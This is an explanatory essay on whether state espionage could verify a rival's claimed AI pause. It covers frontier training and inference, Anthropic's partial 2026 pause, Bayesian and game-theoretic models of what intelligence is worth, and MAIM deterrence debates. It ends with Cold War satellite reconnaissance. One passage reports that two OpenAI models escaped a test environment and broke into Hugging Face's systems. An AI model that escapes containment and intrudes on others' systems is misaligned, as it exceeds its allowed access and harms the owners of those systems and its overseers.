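# State espionage as a check on a rival's claimed AI pause

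## What an AI pause claims and why a rival may not believe it

An AI pause is a declared halt to, or limit on, training or research that would make the most capable AI models more capable. A company can declare one for itself, and a government for every developer on its territory. The work happens inside buildings and computer networks that foreigners cannot enter, so a rival state has little evidence beyond the declaration itself. A rival that believes a false declaration and holds back may fall far behind in a technology of great military and economic importance, while one that disbelieves a true declaration loses a chance to slow a race that both sides may fear. Spying can reduce this uncertainty, and the United States and the Soviet Union used it to check each other's nuclear promises during the Cold War.

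The question was mostly hypothetical for AI until 2026, when the heads of several American developers began to call publicly for slower development. On 6 December that year, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would support a pause if it were worldwide and verifiable and China took part.

### Training, weights and inference

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. Pre-training is the long first stage of this process. Anyone who copies the final weights can run the model without paying to train it. Running a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

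Building models and using them used to be fairly separate activities, but developers now use finished models to do part of the research for the next ones. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* said this could lead to what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system is able to design and develop its own successor with no human help. Amodei said at the end of November that models could not yet do this but might in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Earlier that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A developer can therefore make progress by running a model it already has, which complicates any promise to stop.

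### What "we have paused" can mean

A developer that says it has paused may mean that it has no large training run under way, that it has stopped research that improves capabilities, that it is not using a withheld model internally to speed up its research, or only that it is releasing nothing new. It can keep any one of these promises while breaking the others, and the evidence for each is found in a different place.

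For large training runs, the evidence is mostly physical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long halt. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Outsiders could check such a rule because frontier training needs thousands of costly, specialised chips. Outside monitored buildings, the draft permits no cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

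After finding the chips, monitors would still have to work out whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. A busy data centre is not in itself a sign of cheating, because the same chips serve paying customers. Scher and colleagues think that distinguishing the two uses probably requires inspectors with continuing physical access.

A promise to stop research is harder to check than a limit on training, but without it the limit becomes less effective over time. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year as methods improved. If a model takes C₀ operations to train today, an equally able one will take C₀/3ᵗ after t years. At that rate, a model that now needs 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed limit, could be matched within the limit in about 2.1 years. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate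 that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations 7.2-fold.

Research leaves few physical traces, so evidence of forbidden research comes mainly from people. The draft relies on whistleblower programmes, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. It treats the small number of people with the right skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, as an advantage. It also suggests that inspectors examine the medium-sized training runs that remain legal, because an unfamiliar algorithm in one of them would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

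Internal use of a withheld model may be the hardest to rule out. A model that is helping to design its successor runs on the same chips, in the same buildings, as a model that is answering customers. To tell them apart, a rival would need logs of the model's work or testimony from the staff who assigned it. Scher and colleagues concede that their framework concentrates on preventing training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. This is partly why they want to stop before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI research. METR's finding suggests that, at least at Anthropic, that point is close or already past.

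An incident in July 2026 shows how little evidence outsiders have about what AI developers are doing. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. One was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the company said it had afterwards "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". That may well be true, but a foreign government had only OpenAI's word for it, and might not have known that the prototype existed without the accident.

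Anyone can see whether a company has released a new model, but the absence of a release reveals very little about what the company is building. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, a model that could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in networks their owners believed highly secure. An unreleased model of that kind probably worries a rival intelligence service more than a released one, because the service cannot test it.

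### Pacing, and whether anyone has paused

Much of the 2026 debate was about "pacing", which is a weaker idea than pausing. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the newsletter writer thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

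Amodei, who had signed the statement, went further on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan began with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among developers in democratic countries. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, he still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

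Even "pacing" lacks an agreed meaning. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) pointed out that developers had not yet decided what to limit. It might be models' abilities, the allocation of computing power, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. No one can verify a promise with undefined terms, and a developer accused of breaking one can always answer that it meant something else.

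No frontier developer has declared a stop to all four activities. Anthropic has come closest, with limits it described on 30 November. Those limits compare with the four claims as follows.

| Claim | What Anthropic announced | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No large training run | A delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pre-training its next model | Begin in January if satisfied with its safety and security progress |
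| No capability research | No stop; more staff on security and monitoring | Continue research |
| No internal use of a withheld model | A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to build successors; a later date for one model's full internal deployment | Use the model for research from the fifteenth day |
| No release | A pause in general release of new frontier models | Keep and study the models it has trained |

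These are real sacrifices for a company that had just sold shares to the public, and they fit the broad definition of a pause as a declared limit, but they are brief and partial. The Straits Times noted that Amodei himself had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says the company held back releases so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, which implies that development continues. thezvi reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that his company had at least partially halted work in order to deal with misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. That report is second-hand and vague about what stopped.

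### One side's word, or an agreement

Anthropic's limits are unilateral. A unilateral pause gives rivals no right to check it, and the developer can end it at any time. An agreed pause can include shared definitions, a right to inspect, and a penalty for cheating. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would keep independent means of verifying the other. Scher and colleagues expect officials in each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they still count on intelligence agencies to help locate them.

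The two kinds of pause also differ in how long they could last. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A rival that shares this estimate has reason to doubt any long unilateral pause, because the pausing side would lose its lead. A joint US-Chinese pause would last longer, perhaps a couple of years, before some third party reached the same point.

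Anthropic itself gave reasons to doubt a rival's claimed pause in its June report. In the passages Goldstein quoted, it wrote that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. It thought this would be harder than nuclear arms control because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and their inputs have many innocent uses. It called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever carried on while others paused could take the lead. Governments also took decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind nuclear treaties, and Anthropic did not think the world had that long.

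### How Beijing has answered

The proposals themselves give Chinese officials further reasons for doubt. In his September essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China on pacing but also for continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society put the Chinese objection more calmly, asking what cooperation on safety would consist of if Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

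Anthropic and the US government also disagree about slowing down, which makes a claimed pause harder to believe. President Trump played down the September calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". An official in Beijing who believed all of Anthropic's promises would still have to ask what other American developers were doing, and might wonder about Anthropic's own ties to the state. Goldstein relayed reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, to work on offensive cyber operations, and he presumed that China was among the targets. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* described Anthropic, which had made the call to prepare for a slowdown, as one of the fastest-moving companies at the frontier.

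Leicht and Singer judged that China's September rejection reflected geopolitics more than a settled view, and that its position could change as Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Around the time of a Chinese state visit to Washington that month, the White House took steps to set up a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in his November essay. A hotline is useful in an emergency, but each government chooses what to report.

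Amodei wrote on 6 December that the American industry should not pause alone, but that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause" that included China, "then yes, we should do it", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). This seems inconsistent with his description of a pause as undesirable a week earlier, although one of his reasons then was that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a pause that truly bound China would meet that objection. He thought such a pause was very unlikely, and especially unlikely to last. He wrote that a more realistic outcome was a slowdown in which democracies constrained China through security and export measures while China limited its own development out of concern for Communist Party rule, as summarised in Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development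 if China does* (2026).

Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokeswoman, answered on 8 December that China wanted "genuine multilateralism" and a global governance framework based on broad consensus. She spoke of finding the appropriate level of regulation and preventing AI from getting out of control. Her reply was warmer than Guo's in September, but it did not commit China to a pause or to letting anyone check one.

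### Ways of checking, open and secret

Monitoring means collecting evidence about whether a party is keeping a promise, and verification means judging from that evidence whether it is. Governments can agree on what a satellite photograph shows and still disagree about whether it amounts to a breach.

A state with no right to inspect a rival has two broad ways to monitor it. National technical means are the state's own remote sensors, such as satellites and signal receivers, which it can use without entering the rival's territory. Human intelligence is information from people, including recruited agents, defectors and insiders. Remote sensors are mainly useful for detecting large training runs, which need big buildings and a great deal of electricity, though even then they have limits. A company's staff know whether it has stopped its research or is quietly using a withheld model, but overhead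 photographs will not reveal this. To check promises about these activities without the rival's consent, a state will tend to seek human sources or the company's internal records.

The purpose of the spying matters as much as the method. Verification espionage is spying to learn whether a promise is being kept, while acquisition espionage is spying to obtain the technology itself, for example by copying model weights. A government can learn that a training run has begun without gaining the ability to repeat it, but in practice one kind of espionage can serve the other. Stolen weights that outperformed every released model would show what their developer had been holding back. An engineer who can tell a foreign service whether the research has stopped may also have access to the research, and a company that discovers such a contact can't easily tell which one the foreign service wanted.

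## Theoretical models: what a rival gains by spying on a pause

A developer that has stopped work on its best models has good reason to announce a pause. So does one that is secretly carrying on, since the announcement may persuade others to slow down while it pulls ahead. If both would make the same announcement, a rival learns nothing from it about whether the pause is real. Game theorists call such an announcement cheap talk because a liar can make it as easily as an honest developer.

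Announcing a pause is evidence of one only if the announcement comes with an action that is harder for a cheat than for an honest developer. Halting releases is no harder for a cheat. Letting inspectors in comes closer to meeting this condition, but an honest developer may refuse in order to protect its trade secrets and model weights, so a refusal is only weak evidence of cheating.

It can be unclear whether companies have complied with a pause even when their own government requested it. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked American developers to pause work on mathematics that might help to break encryption, and that it was "unclear if all did". A foreign intelligence service would start with far less access to those developers than their own government has.

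### When information is worth buying

A rival that hears of a pause can match it, race on, or prepare to respond. Preparing means keeping chips and research teams ready and strengthening defences, so that a false pause would do less damage. Frelinger and Mueller of RAND, an American policy research organisation, proposed a roughly similar strategy for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Their strategy would make the country's AI industry more resilient in order to deter conflict during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

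The table gives each choice a value to the rival. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Rival's choice | If the pause is genuine | If the pause is false |
|---|---|---|
| Match the pause | 10 | −50 |
| Prepare to respond | 6 | −10 |
| Race on | 0 | −5 |

The best outcome for the rival is to match a genuine pause, and by far the worst is to match a false one. If p is the probability that the pause is genuine, matching has an expected value of 10p − 50(1 − p), preparing has one of 6p − 10(1 − p), and racing on has one of −5(1 − p). Matching is best when p is above about 0.91, racing on is best when p is below about 0.45, and preparing is best in between. A rival that puts p at 0.7 will therefore prepare, with an expected value of 1.2.

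Perfect knowledge would let this rival match every genuine pause and race against every false one, for an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. Certainty is therefore worth 4.3 to it, and partial information is worth less. Information has value here only if some possible report would change the rival's choice. A report that moved its estimate from 0.7 to 0.8 would be worth nothing, because the rival would go on preparing.

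Preparation also makes spying less valuable, because a state that can survive being deceived has less need to find out whether it has been. Without the option to prepare (the middle row), a rival at 0.7 would keep racing, with an expected payoff of −1.5, and certainty would be worth 7.0 to it instead of 4.3.

This assumes that the rival would rather share a pause than win a race, which many people doubt. Suppose it valued racing against a genuine pause at 12 instead of 0. Racing would then be its best choice in both columns, and no report about the pause could change that. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to AI developers in July 2026. However, it described a situation in which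 all might be safer slowing down together and any that slowed alone risked defeat. That fits the table above equally well, where information about the pause matters a great deal.

The difference depends on how a government weighs victory against danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both tend to accelerate. When the perceived risks are greater, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. One country always builds AGI in this model, so it cannot represent a pause. It does suggest that a government must take the danger seriously before proof of a rival's restraint would change its policy. Even a government in a true prisoner's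 dilemma might want such proof if the game goes on for years, since it can't punish a breach it hasn't noticed.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move an estimate. Suppose the rival starts with a probability of 0.7 that the pause is genuine. Its satellites and other remote sensors would detect cheating with probability 0.6. They would raise a false alarm, suggesting cheating when there is none, with probability 0.05.

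If the sensors find nothing, there are two possible reasons. The pause may be genuine and the sensors rightly silent, which has probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. Or the developer may be cheating and the sensors may have missed it, which has probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The rival's new estimate is the first as a share of both:

P(genuine | silence) = 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.12) ≈ 0.85

That is a real gain in confidence, but it would not change the decision, because preparing is still best at 0.85 in the table above.

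The rival might also have a human source inside the company, who would report cheating with probability 0.7 if it were happening and 0.1 if it were not. If this source also reports nothing, the joint probability falls to 0.665 × 0.9 = 0.5985 for a real pause and 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036 for cheating. The estimated probability that the pause is real then rises to about 0.94, which is high enough for the rival to match it.

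With these numbers, the sensors alone are worth about 0.7 to the rival, entirely because an alarm would make it race. Adding the human source is worth about 1.0 more. An honest developer also gains from the second source, because a rival with only sensors never matches a pause, even when they raise no alarm. With both sources, the rival matches about 86% of genuine pauses (0.95 × 0.9) and 12% of false ones.

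An alarm has a stronger effect than silence. A sensor alarm has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 of being true and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 of being false, so the probability of cheating rises from 0.3 to about 0.84. But this depends heavily on where the rival started. If it had thought cheating unlikely, with a probability of 0.05, the same alarm would raise it to only 0.39:

P(cheating | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.39

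The sensors are as good as before, but most alarms come from honest developers because they far outnumber cheats among the cases the rival is considering. A government that reacted to an alarm as if cheating were 84% certain would be making a serious mistake. Effective monitoring can make this problem worse. If the fear of detection stops most developers from cheating, a larger share of the remaining alarms will be false.

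The example assumes that a pause is either wholly genuine or wholly false, but a developer may stop training and continue its research. It also assumes that the error rates are known, though nobody has measured them for an AI pause. Finally, it covers only one check. If the sensors make twelve independent checks in a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest developer has a 46% chance of setting off at least one.

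The step from 0.85 to 0.94 also assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that once we know whether the developer is cheating, one source's report gives us no further information about the other's. This assumption may well be false, because a developer careful enough to hide a project from satellites would probably hide it from most of its staff too. Suppose the human source has only a 0.3 probability of reporting a project that the sensors have missed. Silence from both sources then justifies an estimate of 0.88 rather than 0.94, and the rival should go on preparing.

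The same problem arises with alarms. Two independent alarms would put the probability of cheating at about 0.97. If the human source was repeating a rumour that began with the satellite pictures, the probability stays at 0.84. Intelligence services are known to become overconfident when they treat two reports with one origin as independent, and a developer that wants to mislead a rival could try to arrange such reports.

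### Whether knowledge makes a race safer

Information that helps the state that gathers it could still make the world more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known argument for this, using a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

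A team receives 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team would want to change alone, under three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every team's capability, as it would if spying were perfect.

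With two teams and e = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What teams know | Disaster risk, μ = 2 | Disaster risk, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 8% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, a strong leader will also cut corners if it sees a competitor close behind. Close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, and this difference in frequency grows as μ rises.

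The result weakens when the teams dislike each other less. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the same formulas give a risk of 67% with full knowledge and 78% when teams know only about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledged that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

Their conclusion depends on the rule that the top score always wins. With that rule, a tiny sacrifice of safety can decide the whole contest between two equal teams. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuilt the model to allow for it. Two states compete, and if their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

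exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and more than 99% when m is 50.

When capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In the high-enmity case (0.9) that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, knowing the rival's capability made the race safer when m was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. They pointed out that the public-knowledge case would also describe a world in which espionage had made secrets impossible to keep.

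They also offered historical examples. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". This was cheap talk, but the US Air Force already feared that it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have avoided some of that build-up. In South Africa's case, better information might have started a race. The country had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking one, but its rivals might have reacted if they had known about its progress. These episodes illustrate the model more than they test it, since each has other explanations and nobody can measure m for a missile programme.

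AI's place on this scale is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected m to be high when a technology develops predictably from an existing one, as much recent AI has. If models can soon design their successors, a small lead might also become a large one. That would put AI in the range where knowledge is dangerous, although a single breakthrough by a weaker competitor would suggest that AI falls outside that range.

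In both models, teams cannot stop racing and choose only how carefully to race. The information at stake is about a rival's ability, not whether it is keeping a promise. I would not conclude from these models that spying to verify a pause is harmful, but they do show a risk, because a source who can confirm that a developer has stopped can often also say how good its AI models are.

This matters most for a unilateral pause, which shrinks the leader's advantage, whereas a joint pause would leave the gap roughly unchanged. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, found that a lagging state facing a moderately hostile leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A rival that learned that the pause was genuine and that it had almost caught up might therefore speed up its own development.

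### Watching in order to threaten

Some writers expect states to do more than spy on each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Their concern was superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built it might be able to dominate every other state if it kept sole control, or might endanger them all if it lost control, so its rivals would have reason to act before the project was finished.

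"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Each side would watch the other's projects and respond to a bid for dominance in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Expecting this, neither side would make the bid. The paper's preferred example of a line that nobody should cross is having a large number of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement.

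Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI work, because spying on rivals' technology is already their job. This seems right, and *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise expects China to follow American AI development closely and competently. But this spying might not reveal enough. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is capable enough of sabotaging it.

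RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there was no obvious threshold at which to attack. They also thought that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeated their warning that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

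The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a more detailed critique, *Refining MAIM* (2025), in its series of essays by individual authors. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Two of them are that the forbidden action must be impossible without crossing the red line, and that the other side must be able to monitor that line. Fully automated research, as a red line, meets neither condition well. AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can move towards the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic shows how far this can go without any obvious moment of crossing. Developers themselves struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge this from a distance.

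The line is also very close to the outcome it should prevent. Arms controllers use "breakout" for a move from apparent compliance to a decisive lead before others can respond. If automated research led to superintelligence within weeks, a rival might detect the breakout and still have no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections have this taking months to years. But those projections describe a process that nobody has observed from beginning to end, and a defence ministry would probably not want to rely on them.

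Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that a state could threaten sabotage to demand inspections, so that it need not depend on espionage alone. MIRI called this circular, because the threat is credible only if the state can tell when the rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to tell. A state could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can see, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI, but this would be blackmail on a scale that MIRI thought unprecedented.

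In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold focused on how governments could misread a rival's AI work. A government might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a push towards superintelligence. It might also miss a better algorithm because it was watching the chips. Arnold's example was DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials because it had needed far less computing power than they expected. A government that believed waiting for more evidence might mean permanent defeat could choose to attack on weak grounds.

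Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but replied that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that their proposals (agreed warnings, gradual steps, shared means of verification) would reduce the danger. They also argued that red lines need not be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, and no rival has taken the grid down.

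This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it does not make AI projects easier to see. The comparison with the power grid is also weaker than it looks, because everyone would know if the grid failed, even if they disagreed about who was responsible, while a rival might not know that automated research had begun. I think the critics have the stronger argument about the visibility of research and internal use of models. Their case is weaker for very large training sites, and MIRI itself recommended moving the red line back to advanced chip factories and concentrations of computing power, where monitoring is practical. A declared pause on large training runs would fit that advice better than the line Hendrycks and his co-authors chose.

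### Threats against a developer that has really paused

A threat to punish cheating works only if it comes with a credible promise to leave honest developers alone. False alarms undermine the promise. Let V be what a developer would gain by carrying on in secret and L what an attack would cost it. Let d be the chance of an attack if it cheats and f the chance if it has honestly paused. Cheating is then worth V − dL on average, and pausing −fL, so the threat keeps the developer honest only if

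(d − f) × L > V

If the rival attacked on every sensor alarm in the earlier example, d would be 0.6 and f would be 0.05, and L would have to be more than 1.8 times V for honesty to be the better choice. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argued that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged. In that case L equals V, and no detection rate is high enough to make honesty the better choice.

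Sabotage would therefore have to make the developer lose more than the project itself. MIRI reached a similar view for a different reason. It expected sabotage only to delay a project, since a developer can restart training from an earlier copy, and concluded that a sufficient threat would probably have to include broader punishment. Broader punishment would deter more, but it would make each mistake much worse.

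A more aggressive rival would not necessarily deter cheating better either. If it attacked on weaker evidence, raising d to 0.8 and f to 0.4, it would catch more cheats, but it would attack honest developers eight times as often, and L would now have to be 2.5 times V. A developer that expects an attack whatever it does has little reason to pause. Even with the original sensors, if the prior probability of cheating were 0.05, about 61% of attacks would be against developers that had kept their word.

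Hendrycks and Khoja's ladder of gradual responses is a partial answer. An alarmed rival could complain or demand an explanation instead of attacking immediately, and an honest developer could then show it what was in the building. This would help in most cases, but the developer must be able to prove that it is not secretly breaking the pause, and the rival must believe that it has time to listen. Covert sabotage, one of the early steps, would particularly confuse a developer that had paused, because it would have broken no promise and might not know whether it had suffered an attack or an accident.

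Mazarr would drop the threat. He proposed that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, while each learned as much as possible about the other's programmes and built up its own resilience. This would make an honest developer safer, but it would also give a cheat less to fear. Mazarr could accept that because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so nobody would gain a sudden and total advantage. Those who expect a rapid leap will find his proposal too weak.

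A developer that has paused under the threat of attack has a strong interest in being believed, so it has reason to let rivals see some evidence it would otherwise keep secret. *Please don't win the AI race* argued similarly that the United States as a whole would remove the threat of preventive strikes by proving that it was not developing superintelligence. But the same developer may hold a powerful unreleased model, whose weights it has to protect from thieves. Hendrycks and Khoja advised against defences that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warned that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Tighter security at a paused laboratory may be innocent, but from outside it looks much like preparation to carry on in secret.

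## The Cold War record: how satellite spying became an accepted check

American officials faced the same difficulty in the 1950s. The Soviet Union kept most of its military sites secret, and the officials could not tell whether the secrecy concealed strength or weakness. Between 1955 and 1972, the two governments went from quarrelling over aerial photography to protecting satellite photography by treaty. This is the best-known case of tolerated monitoring, which the watched side could hinder or punish but chooses to allow.

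### Open Skies and the U-2

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military information and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The plan became known as Open Skies. Nikita Khrushchev turned it down at a buffet that evening. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), by Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information the two intelligence services already had. He also complained that the plan would leave every weapon in place, when the proper way to reduce tension was to disarm.

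Eisenhower then appealed to Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, saying that Zhukov would surely have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov agreed, but only about wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime such photographs would reassure both countries that no surprise attack was coming. Both men had a point, because photographs that show a rival is not preparing to attack also show where its bombers are.

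The Soviet Union also had more secrecy to give up in the exchange and less to gain, because foreigners could already learn a great deal about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings. Its position hardened over the following months. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, it at first accepted aerial photography as a remote part of disarmament but later denied any connection between the two.

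From 1956 the United States flew U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission, taking photographs from heights that Soviet fighters could not reach. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought one down, and the Soviets captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. Khrushchev used the incident to break up a summit in Paris, and Eisenhower ended the flights over Soviet territory.

A replacement, the CORONA satellite programme led by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), was almost ready. It took photographs on film, which it dropped back to Earth in a capsule. Richelson (2007), in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*, reports that CORONA's first successful mission, in August 1960, lasted one day and photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights of the previous four years. Eisenhower remained nervous about Soviet reactions. A smaller American satellite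 had begun intercepting Soviet radar signals in June, and he personally approved each use of it over Soviet territory.

### The missile gap

Khrushchev's boasts had encouraged the mistaken belief in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The new photographs soon corrected it. In an intelligence estimate of June 1961, the CIA director put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, and the US Air Force thought there were more. A revised estimate on 21 September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, cut that to 10–25. The true number was about 4.

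CORONA supplied much of the new evidence, although the CIA also had a source inside the Soviet military. Satellites suited the problem because the first Soviet ICBMs were enormous and needed large launch sites served by railways. Once CORONA had photographed most of the places where a launch site could be, failing to find one was strong evidence that none existed. A 1968 intelligence report, quoted in Isegoria's *They would verify the treaty without on-site inspections, using their own assets*, stated flatly that no new ICBM complexes had appeared in the Soviet Union during the past year. Its analysts were confident that CORONA would have photographed any new complex.

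This kind of confidence depends on a high chance of detection. In the earlier worked example, sensors that caught cheating with probability 0.6 raised a rival's belief in a pause from 0.7 to only 0.85 when they found nothing. If they caught it with probability 0.95 and raised no more false alarms than before, finding nothing would raise that belief to about 0.98. However, The Space Review found signs that by the early 1970s American policymakers overestimated what satellites could verify, while the people who built and operated them worried about their limits.

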